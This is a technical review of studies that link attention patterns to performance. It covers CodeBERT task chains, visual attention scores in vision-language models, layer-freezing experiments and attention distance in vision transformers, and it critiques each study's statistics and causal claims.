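Every sequence of two, three or four different tasks formed a chain, for a total of 12 + 24 + 24 = 60 chains. The last task in each chain was the target. Chen and colleagues compared each chain with a baseline fine-tuned only on the target task. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten copies of each model, testing each copy on a different part (10-fold cross-validation).

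Training on repair first raised the translation score from 70.881 to 74.242. Training on translation first lowered the repair score from 79.566 to 76.824. Both differences were statistically significant, and the longer chains followed the same pattern:

| Target task | No earlier task | Chains that include the other of these two tasks | Chains with only detection tasks before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
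| Translation | 70.881 | 73.882 to 75.058 (11 chains) | 70.739 to 71.000 (4 chains) |
| Repair | 79.566 | 76.824 to 78.120 (11 chains) | 79.616 to 79.825 (4 chains) |

All 22 chains in the third column differed significantly from their baselines, and none of the eight in the last column did. Earlier training usually lowered scores on the two detection tasks. All 15 chains ending in defect detection scored below the baseline, nine of them significantly, and 13 of the 15 chains ending in clone detection also scored below baseline.

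The effect on translation and repair is therefore well established for this model, but it depends little on the order of the earlier tasks. When all three other tasks came before translation, the six possible orders scored between 73.9 and 74.6. Whether repair was among the earlier tasks mattered far more.

### The attention result

To explain the effect, Chen and colleagues examined the two shortest chains, repair then translation and the reverse. They measured how much attention CodeBERT gave to eight kinds of syntax token: identifiers, modifiers, operators, data types, separators, keywords, strings and Booleans. They also measured its attention to method signatures and to if-else, while and return statements, which are four elements of the syntax tree, a representation of a program's grammatical structure.

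Chen and colleagues averaged the attention weights over heads and plotted the results by layer. The model trained on repair and then translation gave more attention to syntax tokens and tree elements than the translation baseline did. The model trained on translation and then repair gave less attention to all of them than the repair baseline did. In both cases, attention changed in the same direction as the score. They concluded that average attention "can be a factor that explains the positive and negative transfers of knowledge".

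This conclusion is cautious, although they also describe performance as positively correlated with attention across all 12 layers. They plot the differences as curves, without the kind of significance test they used for the scores.

### The other explanations in the paper

Chen and colleagues also considered several explanations other than attention. They first tested whether the repair and translation datasets were unusually similar, using the two detection datasets for comparison. To compare the operators, keywords and identifiers in a pair of programs, they divided the number of items the programs shared by the number that appeared in either. They measured similarity in meaning by the cosine similarity of CodeBERT's vectors.

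| Similarity | Repair and translation | Clone and defect detection |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.342 | 0.295 |
| Keywords | 0.247 | 0.305 |
| Identifiers | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Meaning | 0.410 | 0.317 |

They suggest that shared operators and similar meaning could account for the benefit to translation. But two datasets are equally similar whichever comes first, so similarity alone can't explain why one order helps and the other hurts.

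Dataset size differs between the two directions. Translation has the least data, and earlier research on language tasks found that targets with little data usually gain most from an intermediate task. However, translation gained nothing from the two detection tasks, which also have more data. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only 1,000 training examples for one or both tasks. The table gives the BLEU score on each target, where "other task" means repair for the translation target and translation for the repair target.

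| Earlier training | Translation, all data | Translation, 1,000 examples | Repair, all data | Repair, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.881 | 24.841 | 79.566 | 62.965 |
| Other task, 1,000 examples | 72.009 | 38.226 | 79.336 | 70.963 |
| Other task, all data | 74.242 | 49.998 | 76.824 | 77.237 |

With only 1,000 repair examples, training on translation before repair raised the repair score by 14.3 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that dataset size affects the outcome but doesn't fully explain it.

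Chen and colleagues' third candidate was task affinity, a measure of how much one task prepares a model for another. They trained each model on the target task for 100 steps and added up the differences between its loss and that of a model that had already learned the task. For translation, the total was −6.121 after training on repair and −6.987 for plain CodeBERT. For repair, it was −0.763 after training on translation and −3.471 for plain CodeBERT. They took a larger total to mean that a model was further from the trained one, which suggested that earlier training was harmful for both tasks. They concluded that affinity fits the worse results on repair but contradicts the better results on translation.

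That reading is doubtful because all four totals are negative. The larger totals are therefore closer to zero, where the loss would equal the trained model's. This would mean that earlier training helped in both directions, which contradicts the results for repair with all the data but agrees with those for 1,000 examples. That makes sense because 100 steps cover only the beginning of training.

Finally, Chen and colleagues used two probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property of the input from a model's internal vectors. One identified each token's role in the syntax tree, and the other detected misspelled data types. The data-type probe was 90% accurate on the repair baseline's vectors, and training on translation first reduced this to 87.8%. The reported rank correlation between this probe's accuracy and the model's score was 0.638 across the 16 models with repair as the target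 and 0.342 across the 16 with translation as the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that repair depends more on knowledge of data types, which training on translation may have impaired. They acknowledge that the probes don't explain why training on repair helps translation.

The reported correlation for translation appears to have the wrong sign. The paper's probe accuracies and BLEU scores for the 16 translation models give a rank correlation of about −0.34. The 11 models with repair in their chains translated better, but they averaged 85.7% on the data-type probe, compared with 88.2% for the other five. The corresponding repair results are in the paper's replication package, so the printed tables don't show whether the repair correlation of 0.638 has the right sign.

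### How much do two comparisons show?

Attention is the only one of these factors that Chen and colleagues found to match both results. There are several reasons to doubt that attention explains the results, and the paper discusses none of them.

Two matches are weak evidence. If attention were unrelated to performance, each chain would be as likely to show more attention than its baseline as less, and both differences would match the scores a quarter of the time by chance. Comparing many token types and layers adds less evidence than it seems to, because attention has a fixed total and one shift can move many of the curves together.

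The curves may mostly reflect attention sinks. The eight kinds of syntax token cover nearly everything in a Java program except numbers, so if attention to all of them falls, most of the lost attention must go to tokens outside the program's text, probably the special markers at the beginning and end of the input. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT's attention to nouns, objects and negation words was negligible compared with its attention to such markers. A modest change in the markers' share could therefore raise or lower every syntax curve without the model treating any part of the program differently. Some of the change might also come from the part of the attention weights that doesn't affect the output.

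Both differences also have a simple explanation that doesn't involve performance. Training on repair may raise attention to syntax, training on translation may lower it, and the second stage of a chain may only partly undo the first. The model trained on repair first would then attend more to syntax than the translation baseline, and the model trained on translation first would attend less than the repair baseline. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern, and it would happen even if attention to syntax were useless for both tasks.

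The experiment with 1,000 repair examples could distinguish between these explanations. Training on translation first raised the repair score, so if attention to syntax drives performance, the chain should attend to syntax more than its baseline does. If the difference is only left over from training on translation, the chain should attend to syntax less, as it did with all the data. Chen and colleagues don't report attention for these models. If the chain did attend less, someone could still argue that attention matters but other benefits outweighed it. Then a difference in attention would no longer predict which model performs better, and the original two matches would be weaker evidence.

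### The decoder

CodeBERT only encodes the input program. For repair and translation, Chen and colleagues added a decoder, a six-layer transformer that generates the output. The decoder normally started with random parameters, but when a chain included both tasks, the decoder trained on the first task was the starting point for the second. The attention analysis covers only CodeBERT, not the decoder.

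Of the 30 chains that ended in repair or translation, 22 included both tasks, so the final task started with a trained decoder. The scores of all 22 differed significantly from the baseline. In the other eight, only detection tasks came before the final task, so the decoder started from random parameters, and none of the scores changed significantly.

A trained decoder would explain the gains with little data particularly well. A decoder that starts from random parameters has to learn to write code from 1,000 translation examples, and the baseline reached only 24.8 BLEU this way, while a decoder already trained on 122,000 repair examples reached 50.0. It is less clear why a decoder trained on translation would do worse on repair when it has all the repair data. Repair and translation also share more than the decoder, since they are the only two tasks that involve Java. To separate these possibilities,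 one could train the same chains but give the target task a new decoder each time.

### Training attention towards syntax

Two of the paper's co-authors had already tried to increase attention to the same parts of a program. In *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, Gesi and Ahmed (2024) first compared a fine-tuned CodeBERT's correct and incorrect answers on a cloze test, in which the model fills in a missing word in code. The model gave identifiers, modifiers, operators and several tree elements more attention when it answered correctly. Attention to syntax may help, or some programs may be both easier and more likely to attract such attention. For instance, each token in a short program gets a larger share of attention on average.

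Gesi and Ahmed then added a penalty during fine-tuning to make chosen heads attend more to chosen tokens. For comparison, they did the same with tokens selected only by position or function, such as the first token and the separator. The table shows the results for translation and the cloze test. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that also accounts for a program's structure and data flow.

| Target of the penalty | Translation, BLEU | Translation, CodeBLEU | Translation, exact matches | Cloze accuracy |
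|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.99 | 85.10 | 59.00% | 64.57% |
| First token and special markers | 74.83 | 85.35 | 59.31% | 64.71% |
| Next or previous token | 72.05 | 86.79 | 59.73% | 64.86% |
| Syntax tokens | 74.36 | 87.82 | 60.55% | 65.88% |
| Tree elements | 72.91 | 86.55 | 60.82% | 66.27% |
| Syntax tokens and tree elements | 76.88 | 88.23 | 61.93% | 67.82% |

Gesi and Ahmed got the best result on every measure when they pushed attention towards both syntax tokens and tree elements. This is better evidence than the curves from two chains, because they chose what to change and then measured performance. On the cloze test, syntax also produced much larger gains than the comparison patterns did.

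The BLEU scores are harder to interpret, because pushing attention towards the first token and the special markers raised BLEU by 2.84 points, slightly more than pushing it towards syntax tokens did. The first token and special markers have almost no content, so a higher BLEU score after such training needn't mean that the model made better use of the program's syntax. Only pushing attention towards syntax tokens and tree elements together produced a statistically significant improvement in translation.

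Training with the penalty also updated all of the model's parameters, including the feed-forward blocks, so the penalty may have helped partly by changing the vectors the model computes. If so, the same attention maps might not help a model with different vectors. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that training with such a penalty helps than that attention explains the gain.

### A stronger test with the same chains

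As of February 2026, the preprint record of the paper by Chen and colleagues listed only the original October 2024 version and no journal publication. But one could use the chains they trained to test the attention explanation much more thoroughly than the two comparisons did.

For translation, there are 15 chains and a baseline, each with ten trained copies. One could run the copies on the same test programs and measure attention to syntax and to the special markers separately. If attention explains the gains, it should rise in the 11 chains that include repair and stay about the same in the four that don't. For repair, it should fall in the 11 chains that include translation and stay about the same in the other four. The eight chains whose scores didn't change would serve as controls, much like Zhao and Bethard's arbitrary labels. If attention to syntax changed as much in those chains,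 that change couldn't be enough to change the score. The ten copies of each model would also show how much attention varies under the same training regime.

A correlation across all 16 translation models would still be easy to misread. Their scores form two clusters, one near 71 and the other near 74, depending on whether the chain includes repair. Any change that training on repair makes to a model would therefore correlate with the score, whether or not it helped translation. For example, accuracy on the data-type probe falls when translation improves, but the fall is unlikely to cause the improvement.

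A correlation among the 11 chains that include repair would be more informative, because that difference is absent there. Their scores range only from 73.9 to 75.1, so the result might be inconclusive. The models trained on 1,000 repair examples would be a clearer test, because the effect on the score reverses and is five times as large. If attention also reversed, the leftovers of earlier training would no longer be a sufficient explanation. One could then give the baseline's attention maps to the better model, leave its decoder and other parameters unchanged, and measure how much of its advantage remained.

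## Do vision-language models reason better because they attend more to the image?

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and processes them alongside the text, so researchers can measure how much attention the image receives. Chen and colleagues compared attention in only two pairs of models. Luo and colleagues compared attention to the image in ten vision-language models, and also tried to increase it during and after training.

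Luo and colleagues wanted to explain why a text-only cold start prepares vision-language models for reinforcement learning better than a cold start with images, even though examples with images seem closer to the target task.

### The visual attention score

The input to these models contains a system prompt (general instructions), an image and the user's question. For a question token i, in layer l and head h, the visual attention score is

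VASᵢ(l, h) = Σⱼ∈V Aᵢⱼ / Σⱼ∈S Aᵢⱼ

where V is the set of image tokens, S is the set of system prompt tokens and A is the head's attention map. A model's overall score is the average of this ratio over all question tokens, heads and layers.

Luo and colleagues measured the score for ten models, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 200 problems from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. They compared each model's score with its average accuracy on MathVista and three similar benchmarks.

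| Visual attention score | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-OneVision, ThinkLite-VL, MM-Eureka |
| 10 to 15 | Revisual-R1, after its cold start and after reinforcement learning |
| Above 15 | OVR and MiMo-VL, each after its cold start and after reinforcement learning |

The correlation between attention score and accuracy was 0.9616. R1-OneVision, whose cold start included images, scored almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, in every layer. OVR, which had a text-only cold start, scored higher throughout. Luo and colleagues concluded that text-only training works better because it shifts attention towards the image.

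### Ten models from a few families

If the ten models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.84 to 0.99. But six of them are three models measured at two stages of training. Counting each pair once leaves seven points, and the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.76 to 0.99. The four models with low scores are also closely related. If we also counted those four as one, only four points would remain, and the interval would run from roughly 0 to 1. The association may well be real, but these models provide much less evidence for it than ten unrelated ones would.

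The training regimes also differ in more than whether they include images. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists MM-Eureka as trained by reinforcement learning with no cold start, so its low score can't be due to images in the cold start.

Luo and colleagues' own training data is a clearer counterexample. To make it, Gemini 2.5 Pro described each image in detail, a large text model reasoned from the description, and a smaller model inserted phrases such as "check the image again". Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples and their images raised its visual attention score from 7.5 to 10.1 and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49.1% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning the same model on R1-OneVision's data lowered its accuracy to 44.6%. A cold start with images can therefore raise both attention and accuracy, and the quality of the examples' reasoning may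 matter more than whether they include images.

### A ratio with a small denominator

Because the score averages ratios, a small change in a head that gives the system prompt very little attention can have a large effect on it. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the image and 0.60 to the system prompt, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.01. The ratios are 0.5 and 30, so the average is 15.25. If the second head gave the system prompt 0.02 instead, the average would fall to 7.75. That change of one percentage point would move the model from the top group in the table to the bottom one, with no change in its attention to the image.

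The published average scores probably reflect a minority of heads with very high ratios. If every head had a ratio of 7.5, the system prompt could receive at most 1/8.5 of the attention, or 12%. But the system prompt normally comes first in the input, so it probably contains an attention sink, which would take a much larger share in most heads.

A model can also score higher without attending more to the image. Luo and colleagues report that models with text-only cold starts gave the image 15–20% more attention than models trained on multimodal data. But OVR's score is more than 50% higher than R1-OneVision's. If the 15–20% is a relative increase, much of the difference in the score must come from the system prompt receiving a smaller share of attention.

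### Raising the score during training

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to attend more to images. They began with the cold-start data described above and added two penalties, one for low attention to the image and one for high attention to the system prompt. Both had a weight of 0.15, so apart from constants they add up to

−0.15 × average over heads and layers of log(image attention / system prompt attention)

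In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and added a bonus when the ratio of image attention to system prompt attention was higher. Training therefore raised almost the same ratio that the visual attention score measures. The table also shows the accuracy of a second model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, after the same stages.

| Stage | Score, Qwen | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama |
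|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 49.1% | 37.2% |
| Cold start on the new data | 10.1 | 51.0% | 43.2% |
| Cold start with the attention penalties | 13.8 | 52.6% | 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the attention bonus | 18.9 | 56.1% | 46.7% |

The attention score and accuracy rise together, but so would any two quantities that grow during training. Training also rewarded the score directly in the last two stages, so it was bound to rise then.

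The largest gain for Qwen, 3.5 points, came in the last stage, which added reinforcement learning and the attention bonus together. Neither the main experiment nor the Llama experiment in the appendix includes reinforcement learning without the bonus, so ordinary reinforcement learning on 17,900 problems might have produced most of the gain.

The attention penalties are easier to assess because the training data stayed the same. They added 1.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. This is reasonable evidence that such penalties help a little, though they can change more than the model's attention. For Llama, the new data alone accounted for 6.0 of the 9.5 points gained.

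Accuracy on individual benchmarks can also fall when the score rises. When the new data raised Qwen's score to 10.1, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.2% on MMMU, a test of university subjects, and from 62.1% to 61.1% on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding.

### Changing the weights without retraining

Luo and colleagues also changed attention in three already trained models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the cold-start versions of Revisual-R1 and OVR. In every layer, they increased the attention weights on the image by 15% and reduced those on the system prompt by various amounts. Performance on three mathematical benchmarks improved by 1–2% when the reduction was between 0 and 40%.

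This is their best evidence that attention affects accuracy, because they changed the attention weights without changing the model's parameters. Increasing image weights by 15% and reducing system prompt weights by 40% multiplies the ratio of image to system prompt attention in each head by 1.15/0.6, or 1.92. Ignoring any further effects in later layers, that would raise Qwen's visual attention score from 7.5 to about 14.4, slightly more than the 13.8 it reached by training with the attention penalties. That training raised average accuracy on the same three benchmarks by 5.2 points, and changing attention alone produced well under half of that gain at a similar estimated score.

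Training can make finer adjustments than a uniform change to every head, so this estimate may be too low. It may also be too high, since small gains on a few benchmarks can depend on chance and the choice of settings. A useful control would give the extra weight to other tokens, such as those in the question, to check that the gain depends on the image.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Li and colleagues studied reinforcement learning separately from the cold start by comparing models before and after the reinforcement learning stage in three published training recipes: OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual-R1. For each layer, they measured the average attention weight from a reasoning token to an image token. In all three recipes, reinforcement learning raised this average in the middle and later layers and left it almost unchanged in the early layers.

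Li and colleagues also split visual reasoning into three abilities and score each one. The vision score counts questions a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image. The alignment score counts questions it answers correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place. The reasoning score comes from math problems without images. The table shows each score before and after reinforcement learning.

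| Recipe | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual-R1 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Attention to the image rose in all three recipes, but the vision score fell in two of them. If the extra attention helped, it doesn't seem to have done so by making the models depend on the image for more of their correct answers. The alignment score rose each time, but a model can raise that score just by getting better at mathematics, since it would then solve more problems both from the picture and from the description.

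Li and colleagues divided the 28 layers into early, middle and late thirds to locate the improvement. They then built hybrid models that took some thirds from the model after reinforcement learning and the rest from the model before that training. The next table shows the change in score compared with the model before reinforcement learning, in the order OpenMMReasoner, MMR1, Revisual-R1.

| Thirds taken from the later model | Change in alignment | Change in reasoning |
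|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Early only | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle only | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late only | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |

Only the combination of middle and late layers improved both abilities in every recipe, which is why Li and colleagues locate the useful changes there. But the pattern is fragile. Every score is a whole percentage, which suggests that each test had about 100 questions. If so, the standard error of a score near 55% would be about 5 points. In MMR1, the largest gain in reasoning came from the early layers, where attention to the image had hardly changed.

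### Freezing layers during training

Li and colleagues then argued that the gains require changes in the middle and late layers. They repeated reinforcement learning with the OpenMMReasoner recipe on a smaller scale, with one third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
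| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

They conclude that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements in both fine-grained and benchmark metrics", but the table contradicts this. With the late layers frozen, alignment still rose from 21 to 27, three quarters of the ordinary gain, and reasoning rose by the full 8 points. Freezing the middle layers preserved the full gain in alignment and increased the gain in reasoning, but lowered the scores for vision, MathVista and MathVerse.

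The middle and late layers may be able to compensate for each other, so that training needs to change only one group. Researchers would have to freeze both at once to find out. But freezing or copying a layer affects its feed-forward block as well as its attention, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of attention. Measuring attention in the frozen models would help. If alignment improved without a rise in the late layers' attention to the image, that rise couldn't be necessary for the improvement.

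### Where and when models need the image

Attention to an image in the last few layers may not affect the answer much. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) examined eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters as they wrote out their reasoning. Attention to the image peaked within the first few dozen generated tokens, then declined as the models attended more to their own text. Heat maps for the Qwen3-VL models, which show the highest attention to the image from any head in each layer, have their highest values in the middle layers.

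Sammani and Deligiannis then tested whether the models needed the image in the places where they attended to it less. In one experiment, they removed all image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers. In another, they removed them from every layer once the model had generated a certain number of tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers:

| Benchmark | Full access | Last 5 layers removed | Last 10 removed | Last 15 removed | Removed after 50 tokens | Removed after 200 tokens |
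|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 72.30 | 73.05 | 70.52 | 52.13 | 64.60 | 71.67 |
| LogicVista | 50.89 | 47.54 | 39.96 | 26.12 | 34.38 | 49.11 |
| MMStar | 68.00 | 67.47 | 64.47 | 57.20 | 64.20 | 68.00 |
| HallusionBench | 73.82 | 73.50 | 71.29 | 68.87 | 73.92 | 73.92 |

Removing the image from the last five layers made little difference except on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures. Removing it from the last 15 lowered scores by about 20 points on WeMath and 25 on LogicVista. In this case, the highest attention to the image from any head in a layer predicted fairly well whether the model needed the image there.

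Many HallusionBench answers were shorter than 200 tokens, so removing the image after 200 tokens couldn't affect them. On LogicVista, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B lost 5.6 points when the image was removed after 200 tokens, so some long solutions do depend on going back to the image.

These experiments also weaken the case for a plain average over layers. The visual attention score gives extra attention to the image the same weight in the last five layers as in the middle layers, although models can often do without attention to the image in the last five. But the experiments tested what happens when a model loses the image completely. A model may need some attention to the image in its middle layers and gain nothing from more.

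### Attention and correctness within one model

Other researchers compare a single model's attention on questions it gets right with its attention on questions it gets wrong. The two should differ if the model reasons better when it attends well to the image.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was on one part of the image and whether its answer was correct. The study tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL using two measures of concentration. The first was entropy, which is low when a few image patches receive most of the attention and high when it is spread evenly. The second was the number of separate areas that stood out in the attention map. On 3,090 items, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas. The 95%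 confidence intervals ruled out correlations stronger than about 0.05 in either direction.

The results were just as weak for each of the three models separately, so pooling them doesn't explain the lack of a clear relationship. On yes-or-no questions about objects in a picture, these measures had an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 in each model. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

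In one example, Mann and colleagues asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated in one small area, but it wrongly answered no. They read the model's internal vectors layer by layer and found that the correct answer gained support in the first ten layers, then fell behind the wrong one in the fourteenth.

The attention weights did contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, but one trained on a single layer's hidden state reached 0.956. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, which confirms that the models use the image. Showing that the most-attended patches matter more than others would require comparing these drops with the drops from hiding a random 30% of patches.

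### When attention reaches the right place

A model can concentrate its attention on the wrong part of an image. Researchers who know where the relevant information is can check whether the model attends to it, and they have found clearer relationships between attention and performance.

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) used puzzles whose possible answers are drawings, such as rotated shapes or folded paper. They measured the share of image attention that went to the correct drawing while the model wrote its reasoning. Across 200 puzzles, this share correlated with correctness at 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for attention to background patches. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness.

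When the model was right, the correct drawing received 24% of the image attention and the wrong ones averaged 16%. When it was wrong, the drawing it chose received 18% and the correct one 17%, so attention didn't just follow the option the model was about to choose.

This result has two problems. First, Sinha and colleagues measured attention only in the final layer, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that other models usually perform almost as well when the image is removed from their last five layers. Attention in the final layer may therefore be a sign of a good answer without helping to produce it. Second, Sinha and colleagues report an accuracy of 35.7% for the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct drawing, although the model solved 43.5% of the puzzles overall. With a positive correlation, accuracy in that quarter would normally be above average.

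*LaViT* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference using attention from all layers and heads. It used 1,000 questions, each with a box marking the part of the image needed for the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the box received 18.78% of the image attention when the model was right and 9.18% when it was wrong. The paper describes attending to the right area as necessary for correct reasoning.

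The size of the box may explain part of this, since a larger box receives more attention even if the model spreads its attention uniformly. Large objects are probably also easier to recognise. Researchers could correct for box size by dividing each box's share of attention by its share of the image area, or by comparing questions with boxes of similar size.

### Teaching a small model where to look

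Wu and colleagues also changed attention through training, by having a 3-billion-parameter model imitate the 32-billion-parameter model. The small model generated four hidden "latent" tokens before answering. One part of the training made the last token attend to the same image patches as the large model, and another made the latent tokens reproduce the large model's internal representation of the image. The table compares the result with the original small model and with a version that imitated only the large model's written answers.

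| Benchmark | Original | Written answers only | Full method without attention matching | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (visual details) | 62.33 | 65.33 | 64.33 | 67.33 |
| Relative depth | 61.29 | 70.16 | 75.00 | 78.23 |
| IQ test | 24.00 | 28.00 | 30.67 | 32.00 |
| Relative reflectance | 29.85 | 34.33 | 44.03 | 45.52 |
| Spatial relations | 81.12 | 81.82 | 78.32 | 81.82 |

Without attention matching, the method scored 1.3 to 3.5 points lower on every benchmark. On relative depth, it still scored 13.7 points higher than the original model, compared with 16.9 points higher for the full method.

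Changing the length of training can also produce differences of this size. When Wu and colleagues continued training with the full method from 1,000 steps to 1,200, the score fell by 3.3 points on the IQ test and 4.9 on spatial relations. All five scores fell without attention matching, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated training runs would give a better estimate of the effect.

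A model with more concentrated attention does not always perform better than another model either. On relative depth, they report an average entropy of 4.28 for the large model, 4.87 for the original small model and 4.69 for the trained small model. The trained small model had the highest accuracy of the three, although its attention was less concentrated than the large model's.

### Why comparisons between and within models can differ

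These results may seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Attention from | What it measured | Layers | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Question | Image attention divided by system prompt attention | All, averaged | Models |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning | Average weight per image token | Each separately | Stages of training |
| Mann and colleagues | Answer | Concentration within the image | Each separately | Right and wrong answers |
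| Sinha and colleagues | Reasoning | Share of image attention on the correct option | Last | Right and wrong answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer | Share of image attention on the relevant area | All, combined | Right and wrong answers |

Only Luo et al. and Li et al. measured how much attention goes to the image. The other three measures describe how a model divides that attention within the image. If a model doubled its attention to every image patch, none of the three would change. The near-zero correlations that Mann et al. found therefore don't refute the claim that better models attend more to images.

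Even with the same measure, comparisons between and within models can give different answers. Let aₘᵢ be model m's attention to the image on question i, and let yₘᵢ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A between-model correlation uses only each model's averages, āₘ and ȳₘ. A within-model correlation uses the deviations from them, aₘᵢ − āₘ and yₘᵢ − ȳₘ. Knowing one correlation tells us almost nothing about the other. In this made-up example, the better model attends more to the image, but in neither model does attention predict which answers are correct:

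| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Attention to the image when right | 10% | 20% |
| Attention to the image when wrong | 10% | 20% |

Model B could still be better because it attends more to the image. If 10% is too little attention for many problems and 20% is enough, raising model A's attention would improve its accuracy, even though attention hardly varies between questions within either model. But better training could have raised both model B's attention and its accuracy.

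The two comparisons also have different confounders. When different models are compared, differences in training data, base model and amount of training can affect both attention and accuracy. These stay the same within a single model, but the questions differ. If a question is easy because it concerns a large, obvious object, the model may attend more to the right place and also be more likely to answer correctly.

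Researchers could partly avoid both problems by giving a model the same questions before and after a training stage, so that object size and the inherent difficulty of each question stay the same. For each question, they would record the change in attention and whether the answer went from wrong to right. If attention explains the improvement, it should rise more on the questions the model newly gets right than on those it still gets wrong. Training could still have improved attention and reasoning on the same questions for separate reasons, so a positive result would need an intervention to back it up. A negative result would count against average attention as the explanation, unless attention had risen by about the same amount on every question.

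## Does a better model's attention carry its advantage to another model?

One way to test whether attention makes a model better is to give its attention maps to a second model that lacks its training, then measure how much of the advantage the second model gains. Researchers have done this with vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. Earlier studies had tried to explain differences between these models by averaging their attention.

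### Attention distance as an explanation

The usual average for vision transformers is attention distance, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced. It measures how far away in the image a patch's attention goes on average. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, define it for one head as

(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

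where N is the number of patches, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from patch i to patch j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them as a fraction of the distance between opposite corners. If every patch attends only to itself, the result is 0. If every patch spreads its attention equally over an 8 × 8 grid, it is about 0.42.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of pretraining. Supervised pretraining teaches a model to classify labelled images. Contrastive learning teaches it to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling teaches it to reconstruct hidden patches. In the supervised and contrastive models, attention became more global in the higher layers, and the heads in the last three layers attended to almost the same tokens. In the masked model, every layer had some local heads, and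 the heads differed from one another in every layer.

Xie and colleagues inferred that similar heads harm fine-tuning. They removed the last two to eight layers of a supervised model before fine-tuning it, which improved its human pose estimates and left its depth estimates about as good. But removing a layer also removes its feed-forward block. The last layers may also have been unhelpful because supervised pretraining had specialised them for classification, regardless of how similar their heads were.

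Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, also found longer attention distances in contrastive models than in masked ones. Contrastive models do better when researchers freeze the model and train only a linear classifier on its vectors, which Park and colleagues attribute to global attention capturing the shapes of objects. Masked models do better at object detection and, among large models, after full fine-tuning. Park and colleagues attribute this advantage to the contrastive models' attention being nearly the same for every patch.

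*A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) interprets short attention distances less favourably. It suggests that a very small masked model transfers poorly to tasks with little data because its higher layers have low attention distance and entropy. So local attention in the higher layers is a weakness in this explanation but a strength in another. Both explanations could be right about their own models and tasks, but if so, we can't tell from attention distance alone which of two models will perform better.

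Attention distance also depends on details of training. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the lower layers don't learn to attend locally with too little training data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez got local attention from a small dataset by using CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The most local head had a distance of at most 0.024 with CutMix and at least 0.210 without it. Two other common training techniques had no independent effect.

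The average can also miss important differences. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proposes another measure because attention distance doesn't show whether different patches attend to the same region.

### Copying the attention maps

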